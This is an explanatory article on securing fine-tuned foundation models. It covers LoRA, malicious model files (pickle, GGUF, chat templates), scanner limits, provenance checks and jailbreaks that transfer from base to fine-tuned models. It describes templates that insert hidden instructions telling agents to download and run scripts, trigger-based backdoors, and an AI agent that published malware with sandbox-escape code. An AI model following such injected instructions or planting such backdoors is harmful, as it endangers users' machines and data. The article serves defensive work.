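# Securing fine-tuned foundation models: checking the base model, scanning for defects and deciding what to fix before deployment

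## What does an organisation take on when it fine-tunes someone else's model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training one from scratch takes more data and computing power than most organisations can afford, so they usually take a model that another company trained and train it further on a smaller set of examples from their own work. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is the base model. Some researchers use "base model" only for a model that has just finished its first, general training. Here the term also covers models that have already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which companies often choose, because the security concern is that someone else made the model.

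A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and the leading models now have more than a trillion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Nobody can tell what a model will do in a given situation by reading its weights, as a programmer would read source code. An organisation that puts a fine-tuned model into a product is therefore responsible for something it did not build and can only partly inspect.

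The gains can be large enough to make that a reasonable trade. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, two engineers at the rental platform Airbnb, describes a model that screens content for breaches of the company's rules on pricing and payment. It has to return a score within 200 milliseconds, thousands of times a minute. The engineers fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma4-E2B, on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its F1 score rose from 0.563 to 0.902, where 1 would mean that it caught every breach and raised no false alarms. It then matched the best commercial models at about a hundredth of the cost. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, however, paying a provider for each request was cheaper than renting a processor.

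### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. For each training example, the software measures the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer, then adjusts all the weights to raise it. The result is a new set of weights as large as the original. Training needs far more memory than running the model, because the machine must store several extra numbers per weight to calculate each adjustment. Thinking Machines estimated that full fine-tuning takes about ten times as much hardware as running the same model.

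Most of the cheaper alternatives descend from a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. A model keeps most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and each matrix W turns one list of numbers x into another list, Wx. LoRA leaves W exactly as it was and adds a second matrix, the product of two thin ones, so that the output becomes

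Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The engineer chooses r, called the rank, and keeps it small. In practice, a fixed scaling factor also multiplies BA. Training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model when fine-tuning begins. The adapter is the set of trained B and A pairs.

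A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 to train, about 0.8% as many. The adapter's size grows in proportion to the rank.

The saving can be even greater across a whole model, because the engineer may leave many matrices without an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which shrank the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

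The size of an adapter file is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. LoRA did just as well on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. When the researchers trained models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, an adapter of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Even an adapter of that rank has about 3 million weights for a model with 8 billion.

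Two models can also differ even when they score equally on a task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found that their structures were very different. If a team tests a LoRA version and then ships a fully fine-tuned one, it has not tested the model it ships.

The formula leaves the base model's W unaltered, so anything wrong with it remains in the deployed model unless BA happens to counteract it. Ordinary training on, say, customer-service examples doesn't specifically train BA to do that.

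### What arrives in a download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes these models from fully open-source models, whose developers also release the code and training data. Most well-known downloadable models are only open-weight, so an outsider can have all of a model's weights without knowing what text it was trained on.

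A model download is typically a folder containing the weights and other files, several of which affect what the model does or what happens on the machine that loads it.

| Part | What it is for | What a tampered version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, often split over several large files | Alter anything the model writes; in some older file formats, run code on loading |
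| Configuration | The number and size of the layers, and settings for the loading software | Stop the model from working properly, or direct the software to other code |
| Tokenizer | The rules for cutting text into tokens and numbering them | Give the model different text from what the user typed |
| Chat template | A short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Add instructions that the user never sees |
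| Code (sometimes) | Support for model designs that standard software cannot load | Anything that the account running it has permission to do |

An adapter is a much smaller download because it holds only the B and A matrices and a record of their base model. It is useless without that base model, so anyone who downloads an adapter relies on two suppliers.

Before deployment, engineers often process the files in two further ways, and both affect what a later check can establish. The first is merging. Instead of computing Wx and BAx separately each time, they add BA to W once and save the sum, so the adapter adds no delay in use. Subtracting BA recovers the original W (Hu et al.), but only someone who kept the adapter can do this. Someone who has only the merged file cannot tell which part of the matrix came from the base model and which from fine-tuning. Other teams keep the adapters separate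 so that one server can hold a single base model and switch among many adapters. Every product on that server then shares the base model's flaws.

The second is quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Many models come with 16 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, 8 GB at 8 bits and a little over 4 GB at 4 bits. In their comparison, Gibson and Elmalaha ran models of up to 12 billion weights at 16 bits and used existing public 8-bit or 4-bit versions of larger ones. Quantisation rounds the weights, and no one can recover the original values from the smaller file alone. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but its weights differ, so a test of the original is only indirect evidence about it. If a third party quantised the model, the organisation has taken on another supplier.

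### Fine-tuning through a provider

Companies can also fine-tune a commercial model whose weights stay with the provider. In Microsoft's service, for instance, the customer prepares and uploads a file of example conversations. Microsoft runs the training on its own machines, and the customer's software then sends requests to the new model by name.

When the provider hosts the model, the customer avoids the risks of running a model file on its own computers. The customer can send prompts and read the answers, but cannot scan the files, search the weights for signs of tampering or compare them with an earlier copy. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, writes in its AI governance framework that such customers depend entirely on the provider's integrity and transparency. It lists problems they could not see, from tampered training data and weights to compromised processor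 firmware. Hosted models are not necessarily less safe. A large provider may well guard its files better than most of its customers could, though customers have to take that on trust.

Microsoft's service offers several open-weight models for fine-tuning as well as closed ones, including a Qwen model among the open-weight ones, so the two routes don't correspond exactly to open-weight and closed models. The useful question about any fine-tuned model is therefore who holds the finished weights.

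Whether an organisation fine-tunes through a provider's service or downloads the weights also determines who can repair the model later. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to a company notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum, existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. A customer who discovers a defect in February 2027 will still have the model but won't be able to retrain it there. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model can keep using and retraining it for as long as they like, but nobody will patch that copy for them.

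### Airbnb's Qwen models

In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the results of a joint investigation with the House Committee on Homeland Security into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency summary, reports that one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

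"Customised" may mean just that a model was given a set of standing instructions. A blog post on the report, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), describes the summarising model, but not the assistant, as fine-tuned. The report has a policy aim, since the two Republican chairmen behind it want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure. Its usage figures, however, come from Airbnb itself. Its claims about how Chinese models behave need separate evidence.

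Airbnb said it had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. This is normal for open-weight models, and it means no contract obliges Alibaba to warn Airbnb of a flaw or fix it. The committees accept that running the models in the United States makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China, but a flaw in the weights has the same effect wherever the server is.

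Sometimes the buyer does not know whose model it has. In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee note that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Their example is Composer 2, the flagship model of the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Replacing a model can also be slow. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, although it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost at once.

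### Three kinds of defect

A model like Airbnb's summariser can have three kinds of fault, which differ in where they lie and when they were introduced.

**Malicious files** attack the computer rather than the model's responses. Hidden code in a downloaded file can run as soon as an engineer loads the model, and it can access whatever that machine can access. For a model that summarises support calls, this could include the customers' records. Attackers have put such files on public model repositories.

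**Inherited defects in the weights** come with the base model and remain after fine-tuning. Some are ordinary weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, where it follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. For example, a guest could add a line to a support message telling the model to describe the complaint as resolved. Backdoors are rarer and more worrying. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or condition, known as the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass every ordinary test.

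Fine-tuning can create defects that were not in the base model. It can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intended this. The model can also memorise private details from the training examples and repeat them to strangers. An attacker who slips examples into the training data can plant a backdoor.

The headings overlap. A tampered chat template arrives as a file but does harm through the model's answers, and a backdoor may come from the base model's developer or from the organisation's own data. Running the same test on the base model and the fine-tuned one, with the same template and settings, often shows where a defect came from. If both models fail, the defect was probably inherited. If only the fine-tuned model fails, the defect probably came from the fine-tuning, or from the merging or quantisation that followed. The comparison doesn't work for a backdoor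 whose trigger the testers don't know, because both models will pass.

Security teams use three terms to describe the results of such tests. A finding is one reported defect, together with the evidence for it. Severity rates how much harm the defect could do in the product where the model runs and how easily someone could cause that harm, with "critical" and "high" as the top grades. Triage means confirming findings and deciding which to fix first, investigate further or accept. Scale matters to all three. At 250,000 summaries a day, a fault that spoils one in 10,000 would spoil about 25 daily.

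## Are the downloaded files safe, and are they what they claim to be?

The check for malicious files comes first because some of them do damage when an engineer loads the model, before anyone has sent it a prompt. Hugging Face is the largest public source of open-weight models, with more than three million model repositories. A repository is a folder of files with a record of every change. Anyone with an account can publish one, so a team needs to check that the files it downloads are safe and are the model named on the page.

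### How a model file can do harm

The oldest danger is pickle, a Python format for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, saves weights this way by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import functions and others call them with arguments that the file supplies. They normally reassemble tables of weights, but a malicious file can also use them to run any code its author likes. It can then reassemble the weights as usual, so the engineer notices nothing.

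By default, PyTorch 2.6 and later versions call only functions on an approved list when loading a pickle file. Strict lists also block some legitimate models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) discusses PickleBall, a research tool that identifies the functions each kind of model needs and permits only those. In its evaluation, PickleBall blocked every malicious file but failed to load 20% of the harmless models. Engineers may turn the protection off if it keeps blocking harmless models.

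A repository can also contain Python code for model designs that Transformers, Hugging Face's standard loading library, does not yet support. The configuration file points to the code, and Transformers runs it if the engineer has set trust_remote_code to true. The code can run before the library reads any weights, so the format of the weights does not protect against it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) made the first large-scale study of this practice, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, and call it a critical security concern.

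Leaving trust_remote_code off is sensible but has not always been enough. In June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes how an attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file and have it run during a routine load, even with trust_remote_code set to false. Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) lists versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x as affected.

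A chat template, written in a language called Jinja, runs each time the model is about to reply. Many loading programs prevent it from reaching the operating system, but an altered template can still add instructions that the user never sees. These instructions might lead the model to recommend a dangerous command. If the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a command line, they might lead it to run the command itself.

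The last hiding place is the end of a GGUF file. GGUF is the usual format for running a model on one's own computer with software such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. A single file holds the settings, the chat template and the weights. Its opening section lists where each matrix of weights begins and ends, and the loading software follows that list, so it never reads anything after the last matrix. An attacker can put a program there without changing how the model behaves, but the program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

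Safetensors, a newer format for weights, closes two of these routes. The file contains a short description of the matrices followed by their numbers, with no instructions for Python to run. Its loader also rejects any file that the declared matrices do not fill exactly, so a program cannot be added at the end. Hugging Face notes that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format.

The chat template sits in a separate file next to the weights, so an attacker can alter it just as easily. A repository of safetensors files can also include Python code and a configuration that points to it. Safetensors offers no protection against a backdoor in the weights, because the file format doesn't affect how the model behaves when it runs.

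### Four campaigns from autumn 2026

On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a security research project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the title's figure is at best an upper limit on the number of victims, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

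An account named Mir2k had published two of the five, both advertised as "uncensored" versions of well-known models. Each file had a Windows program after the last matrix that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. The templates were clean when the account uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November it replaced both templates with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it would unpack and start the hidden program. Someone who downloaded the file on 25 November therefore had the malicious program but not the template that produced the command, and any approval of the repository that day did not cover the new template.

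The other three models, from an account named timdedid, were identical copies of a small Qwen model. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The trigger is so common that most people, including testers, would have set it off within minutes, but testers with no agent tools connected might have seen nothing odd.

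The five malicious models came from Malspark's search for templates that insert hidden instructions and for data concealed in GGUF files, so five is not the total on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Malspark parsed 572,184 templates without running them. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310. Neither figure covers pickle files or repository code.

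Ali and Case examined 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious models, about one in 2,600. They also cite an earlier study, MalHug, that found 91 among more than 705,000, about one in 7,700. The rates are hard to compare because the studies used different methods and because a search of new uploads can catch files that Hugging Face would later have removed.

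In October 2026, Pluto Security reported a campaign that relied entirely on repository code. Antipov (2026) recounts in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company found 31 malicious repositories, under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker hoped to reach people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

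The attacker didn't need a software flaw, because anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code had allowed its code to run. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet received only about $5,000, and cautioned against treating the download count as the number of infected servers.

On 24 November, the software security company JFrog reported a smaller case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. An AI agent had published a fake Llama model containing a program that stole passwords and access keys. This program was in both the repository's Python code and two pickle files, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and Transformers runs the template in a sandbox, but some servers process templates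 without one.

The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's secrets on Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories later that day. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

Checking the file size, which needs no security tool, would have exposed some of these fakes. A model with one billion weights is about 2 GB at 16 bits per weight. In March 2026, a repository posing as a Qwen2 model held only a 10.2 KB pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported "No issue" or not finished, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*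 (2026).

### How file scanners work and what they miss

Most file scanners are static: they read a file without loading it. For a pickle file, the scanner lists the functions that the file's instructions would import and compares them with a denylist of functions known to be dangerous or an allowlist of functions known to be safe. Among the open-source tools, ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, Fickling an allowlist and PickleScan both, according to *DITTO* (2026). A denylist misses any dangerous function that whoever wrote it did not think of, while an allowlist flags every unfamiliar function, including those in many harmless models. Both lists contain only names, so they cannot account for a function that is harmless with one argument and destructive with another.

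Hugging Face runs several scanners on public repositories, including ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and its own check of pickle imports. It also shows results from Protect AI's Guardian, JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the results of many security tools. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has added detection of malicious code in common pickle-based files.

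Users see the most severe label that any scanner gives. This rule reduces missed threats but increases false alarms. In the tests in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Protect AI's scanner was the only one to catch one of the malicious files, and users still saw "Unsafe" because of the rule. But JFrog's scanner also gave that label to harmless models that used the Keras library's feature for storing custom code. JFrog warns in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones are not marked that way.

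Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with no result may still be waiting in the queue, or its scan may have failed, so a missing label doesn't mean the file passed. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A GGUF file for a model with 8 billion weights exceeds that limit even at 4 bits per weight.

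Two recent studies tested the open-source scanners. Ali and Case ran four of them on the 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face. In *Beyond F1* (2026), eBay engineers Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped variants of the same file into families. They knew the correct label for 135 families, of which 70 were malicious and 65 harmless.

| Scanner | Share of the 41 real malicious models caught | Families with a verdict, out of 135 | False alarms among harmless families with a verdict |
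|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 67 | 0 of 45 |
| PickleScan | 56% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fickling | 80% | 110 | 50 of 50 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 135 | 60 of 65 |

Every verdict ModelScan gave in the eBay test was correct, but it could not complete its analysis for about half of the families, including 48 of the 70 malicious ones. An automated pipeline that treats "no threat reported" as a pass would have let all 48 through. ModelAudit and Fickling flagged those 48, but they also flagged nearly every harmless file they gave a verdict on. Running all three and rejecting whatever any of them flagged gave the same result as running ModelAudit alone.

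The false-alarm figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use because Lan and colleagues built most of their harmless files around unusual but legitimate ways of saving objects, which a cautious scanner would reasonably flag. They did not include safetensors or GGUF files, so the results don't show how the tools handle those formats.

When malicious files are rare, most alarms can be false even if the scanner has a low false alarm rate. Suppose a scanner catches 93% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 models with the proportion of malicious files that Ali and Case found, it would correctly flag about 36 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Someone would have to review the evidence for every alarm, though only about one in 29 would be real.

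The alternative is to run the model in isolation and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads the model, gives it an artificial input and records the resulting requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection. It is difficult to tell which requests come from the model, because loading one with ordinary software can produce thousands. An earlier method that lacked this information was wrong about 84% of the models it flagged. ModelShield tags each request with the loading or running step that caused it and compares the sequence with 195 known attack patterns. In a separate test it raised no false alarms, and half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

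Researchers have published 29 ways of disguising malicious model files; ModelShield caught them all, while no static scanner in the comparison did.

Running the model can also miss threats, because the tool can only report what happens during the run. The Mir2k files would probably have passed, since loading them does nothing harmful and printing a dangerous command does not execute it. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag those files either. Pluto Security's fakes passed because the scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the threat was ordinary Python code.

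Each attack therefore needs its own check. A pickle scanner finds dangerous imports. Comparing the template with the original reveals added instructions, and comparing a GGUF file's actual length with the length implied by its opening section reveals extra data. Malspark released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks templates and looks for hidden data. KIberblick had not tested it, and advises reading its code first and preferably running it in isolation.

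### Tracing where a file came from

Confirming that a file is the model its publisher claims depends on provenance, the record of who made the file and what has happened to it since. No scanner can confirm this.

Requesting a repository by name normally fetches its newest version, which its owner can replace at any time. Each saved version, or commit, also has a permanent identifier, and an engineer can set the loading software to fetch only that version, which is called pinning. A team that had pinned one of the Mir2k repositories before 26 November would have kept the clean template, but also the malicious program at the end of the file, which was already there.

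A hash serves a similar purpose for a single file. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one on the developer's official page, the file is identical to the developer's. Hashes also help find malicious files under other names. KIberblick found that a model still available from Ollama on 29 November, with 173 downloads, had the same hash as one of the timdedid files. By then, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

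A matching hash is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. An attacker who controlled the hub could replace both a file and its hash. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. The company saw no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

A digital signature deals with this weakness. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents. An attacker who breaks into the hub can replace the file but cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key.

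Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a signing format designed for models, which often consist of many large files. Its software calculates a hash for each file and signs a list of the hashes, so verification fails if any listed file is removed or replaced. This protects the chat template and the configuration only if the publisher includes them in the list along with the weights.

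A valid signature shows where a file came from but not that the file is safe, as Hugging Face notes about signed commits. Verifying a signature involves a calculation on the file's contents and a key, and never runs the model. If Mir2k had signed its files, the signatures would have been valid and would have shown that the files came from Mir2k. A signature would also be valid if a reputable company signed a model without knowing that someone had put a backdoor into its training data. Signatures are useful when a team already has reason to trust the signer and needs to rule out an impostor.

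An AI bill of materials records what went into a model: the base model and its version, the datasets, the licences and the file hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common standards for listing software components, both have fields for this. With this record, a company can find every product that contains a particular base model within minutes of hearing about a defect. However, a bill of materials doesn't prove that the information in it is accurate or complete. Anysphere did not disclose that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot AI model, and a bill of materials from the company could have left that out too.

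Lineage tests offer some independent evidence, because fine-tuning leaves traces of the base model. Take a matrix W from the official base model and the corresponding matrix W′ from a model whose publisher claims to have fine-tuned it. If the publisher merged a LoRA adapter of rank r, then

W′ − W = BA,

and the difference has rank at most r, apart from small rounding errors. A tester can calculate this directly. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the difference has at most 16 independent directions, whereas the difference between two unrelated matrices would normally have 4,096.

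After full fine-tuning, the rank is no longer a reliable sign, but the size of the change usually is. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The ratio ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖ is usually close to zero if W′ is a lightly fine-tuned copy of W, and about √2, or 1.41, if the two are unrelated and of similar size.

Quantisation makes these comparisons less reliable, and a publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange the weights without changing its behaviour. Testers who have no access to the weights can compare the two models' answers to many prompts, but this is weaker evidence, because one model may have been trained on the other's output. Even a clear result shows only which model the download was derived from. A model derived from Qwen can still contain a backdoor that someone added later.

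Account names can mislead too. In JFrog's case, the attacker renamed the account between the two fake models, and only its internal identifier showed that it was the same account. If a publisher deletes or renames its account, someone else may be able to register the old name, and software that loads the model by name could then fetch that person's files. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, presumably to attract anyone who searched for them early.

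Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. Pluto Security's most successful fake had 28,412 downloads. HiddenLayer's *malware found in trending hugging face repository open oss privacy filter* describes a trending Hugging Face repository containing a program that stole files and took screenshots.

### An intake procedure

The steps below put the easy checks first and prevent any code in the download from running until someone has read it. They apply to base models, adapters and quantised copies, but customers cannot carry them out if their provider keeps the weights.

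1. Follow the link from the developer's own website to its repository instead of searching for the model by name. Check which account owns the repository and how long it has been active. If the developer has not published a quantised version, consider making one from the official weights, which removes a supplier from the chain.

2. Choose a commit and record its identifier. Compare the size of the files with the advertised number of weights. Where the developer offers safetensors, take those and leave the pickle files behind.

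3. Download that commit to an isolated machine that holds no passwords, access keys or customer data. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of every file and compare it with the developer's. If there is a signature, verify it with a public key obtained from somewhere other than the repository.

4. Read the small files before loading anything. Look in the configuration for entries that point to Python code, and compare the chat template line by line with the one the original developer published. If the model needs its own code, a programmer should read all of it or the team should choose another model. Some loading programs, llama.cpp among them, accept a separate template file, so a team can use a template it has reviewed in place of the one in the download.

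5. Scan the exact commit that the team intends to use. Commercial scanners such as the one in Palo Alto Networks' *Scan a Hugging Face Model* accept its identifier. Use tools suited to the format, and for a GGUF file include a check for data after the last matrix. Treat an error, a timeout or a missing result as an open question and never as a pass. When a scanner raises an alarm, read which function or file caused it before deciding.

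6. Load the model for the first time on the isolated machine, with current versions of PyTorch and Transformers, trust_remote_code off and no connection to the internet. Record any attempt to start another program, open a connection or read files unrelated to the model. If the only available weights are in pickle format, convert them to safetensors here and keep only the converted copy.

7. Copy the approved files to an internal store, together with their hashes, the commit and a bill of materials. Production servers should load models only from there. If a server has to download from Hugging Face directly, block it from uploading, since JFrog's attacker sent stolen data out by saving it to a Hugging Face repository.

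8. Repeat the checks for every new version, however small the change. After fine-tuning, merging or quantising, record the hashes of the new files and sign them, so that the model the testers examine is demonstrably the one that goes into the product.

If a check confirms that a file is malicious after someone has loaded it, the security team should disconnect the machine, keep the file as evidence and use a different computer to replace every password and key that the machine could reach.

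## Which defects of the base model survive fine-tuning?

A model can pass every file check and still write insecure code or follow an instruction hidden in a customer's email. These weaknesses lie in the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave most of them in place. Whether a backdoor survives is harder to predict, since a little clean training removed backdoors in some experiments and barely weakened them in others.

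### Why flaws persist

Fine-tuning corrects only the errors that the model makes on the training examples. Suppose a base model has a flaw that appears only when a message contains an unusual phrase, and a company fine-tunes it on 50,000 ordinary support conversations. If none of the conversations contains the phrase, the model never makes the mistake during training, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct.

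A short calculation also shows how a flaw can fade by accident. Let g(D) be the gradient on the fine-tuning data D. This is a list with one number per trainable weight, showing how quickly the model's error on D would rise if that weight increased. In its simplest form, a training step changes the weights by −η g(D), where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineer chooses. Now take an input t that exposes the flaw, and let g(t) be the same kind of list for t, with the error measured against the answer the model ought to give. The step changes the error on t by about

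−η g(t) · g(D),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is near zero, the step leaves the flaw alone. A positive total shrinks the flaw even though t is not in the data, and a negative one makes it worse. Training on support conversations may therefore weaken a flaw that depends on the same weights as everyday replies, while a flaw tied to a rare phrase can go untouched.

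### Jailbreaks that carry over

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks made for a base model still work on models fine-tuned from it. In its threat model, a developer publishes a base model's weights, and a company fine-tunes that model on private data and offers the result as a service. The attacker can download the base model and study its internals, but has no access to the company's weights or data. In the main experiments, the attacker also prepares the prompts without sending the service any test messages, so the company's logs would contain no trace of the attack until a finished prompt arrived.

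The attacker needs to know which base model the company used. Companies often announce it, as the coding services Replit and Phind have done. If they don't, the attacker can often work it out from the service's answers. Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify the base model more than 90% of the time.

The researchers fine-tuned eight base models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Baichuan, all of which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of five public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics), producing 40 fine-tuned models. Both the base and fine-tuned models refused harmful requests almost every time when the requests contained no jailbreak, so a team that tested only with plain requests would have concluded that all 40 were safe.

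To measure inheritance they used the transfer success rate, or TSR. For N attack prompts x₁ to x_N,

TSR = (1/N) × Σ J(base, xᵢ) × J(tuned, xᵢ).

J is 1 if the judge, a language model, classifies the answer as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when the same prompt jailbreaks both models. N also includes prompts that failed on the base model, so the TSR understates the share of working jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning. Dividing the TSR by the success rate on the base model gives a rough estimate of that share.

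The table gives results for 100 harmful requests, with each TSR averaged over the five fine-tuned versions. GCG is a standard published attack. Tan and colleagues designed their own attack to produce prompts that transfer.

| Base model | GCG: success on the base model | GCG: TSR | Tan and colleagues' attack: TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
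| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

Between 36% and 56% of the GCG jailbreak prompts that worked on a base model also worked on its fine-tuned versions. The study's own attack, which was designed to transfer, did much better. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 87% of the time against the base model and had a transfer success rate (TSR) of 69.6%, so about four in five of its working prompts also worked after fine-tuning.

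The company's choice of fine-tuning method made little difference. For models fine-tuned on one of the general instruction sets, the TSR averaged 75% after full fine-tuning and 77% with LoRA. Quantising the fully fine-tuned models left the TSR at 76% with 8 bits and 74% with 4 bits. Further training on human preferences between answers, a common way of making models safer, lowered it only to 67%. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data also had little effect on the TSR for Llama 2 7B.

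The problem also occurred in larger models. Rates ran from 58% to 85% for models with one to three billion weights and from 52% to 64% for two models with 70 billion. However, the researchers fine-tuned the larger models only with LoRA, and they caution that full fine-tuning at that size might give a different result.

### Inherited weaknesses and shared ones

A jailbreak that works on both a base model and its fine-tuned version isn't necessarily inherited, because it might work on almost any model. To check, Tan and colleagues also attacked the fine-tuned models with prompts made on unrelated base models. With GCG, prompts made on a model's own base worked best in every comparison. In a related test, they made prompts on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. Those prompts had a TSR of 40.2% on the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6% on those of Llama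 2 13B and 2.8% on those of Qwen2.5.

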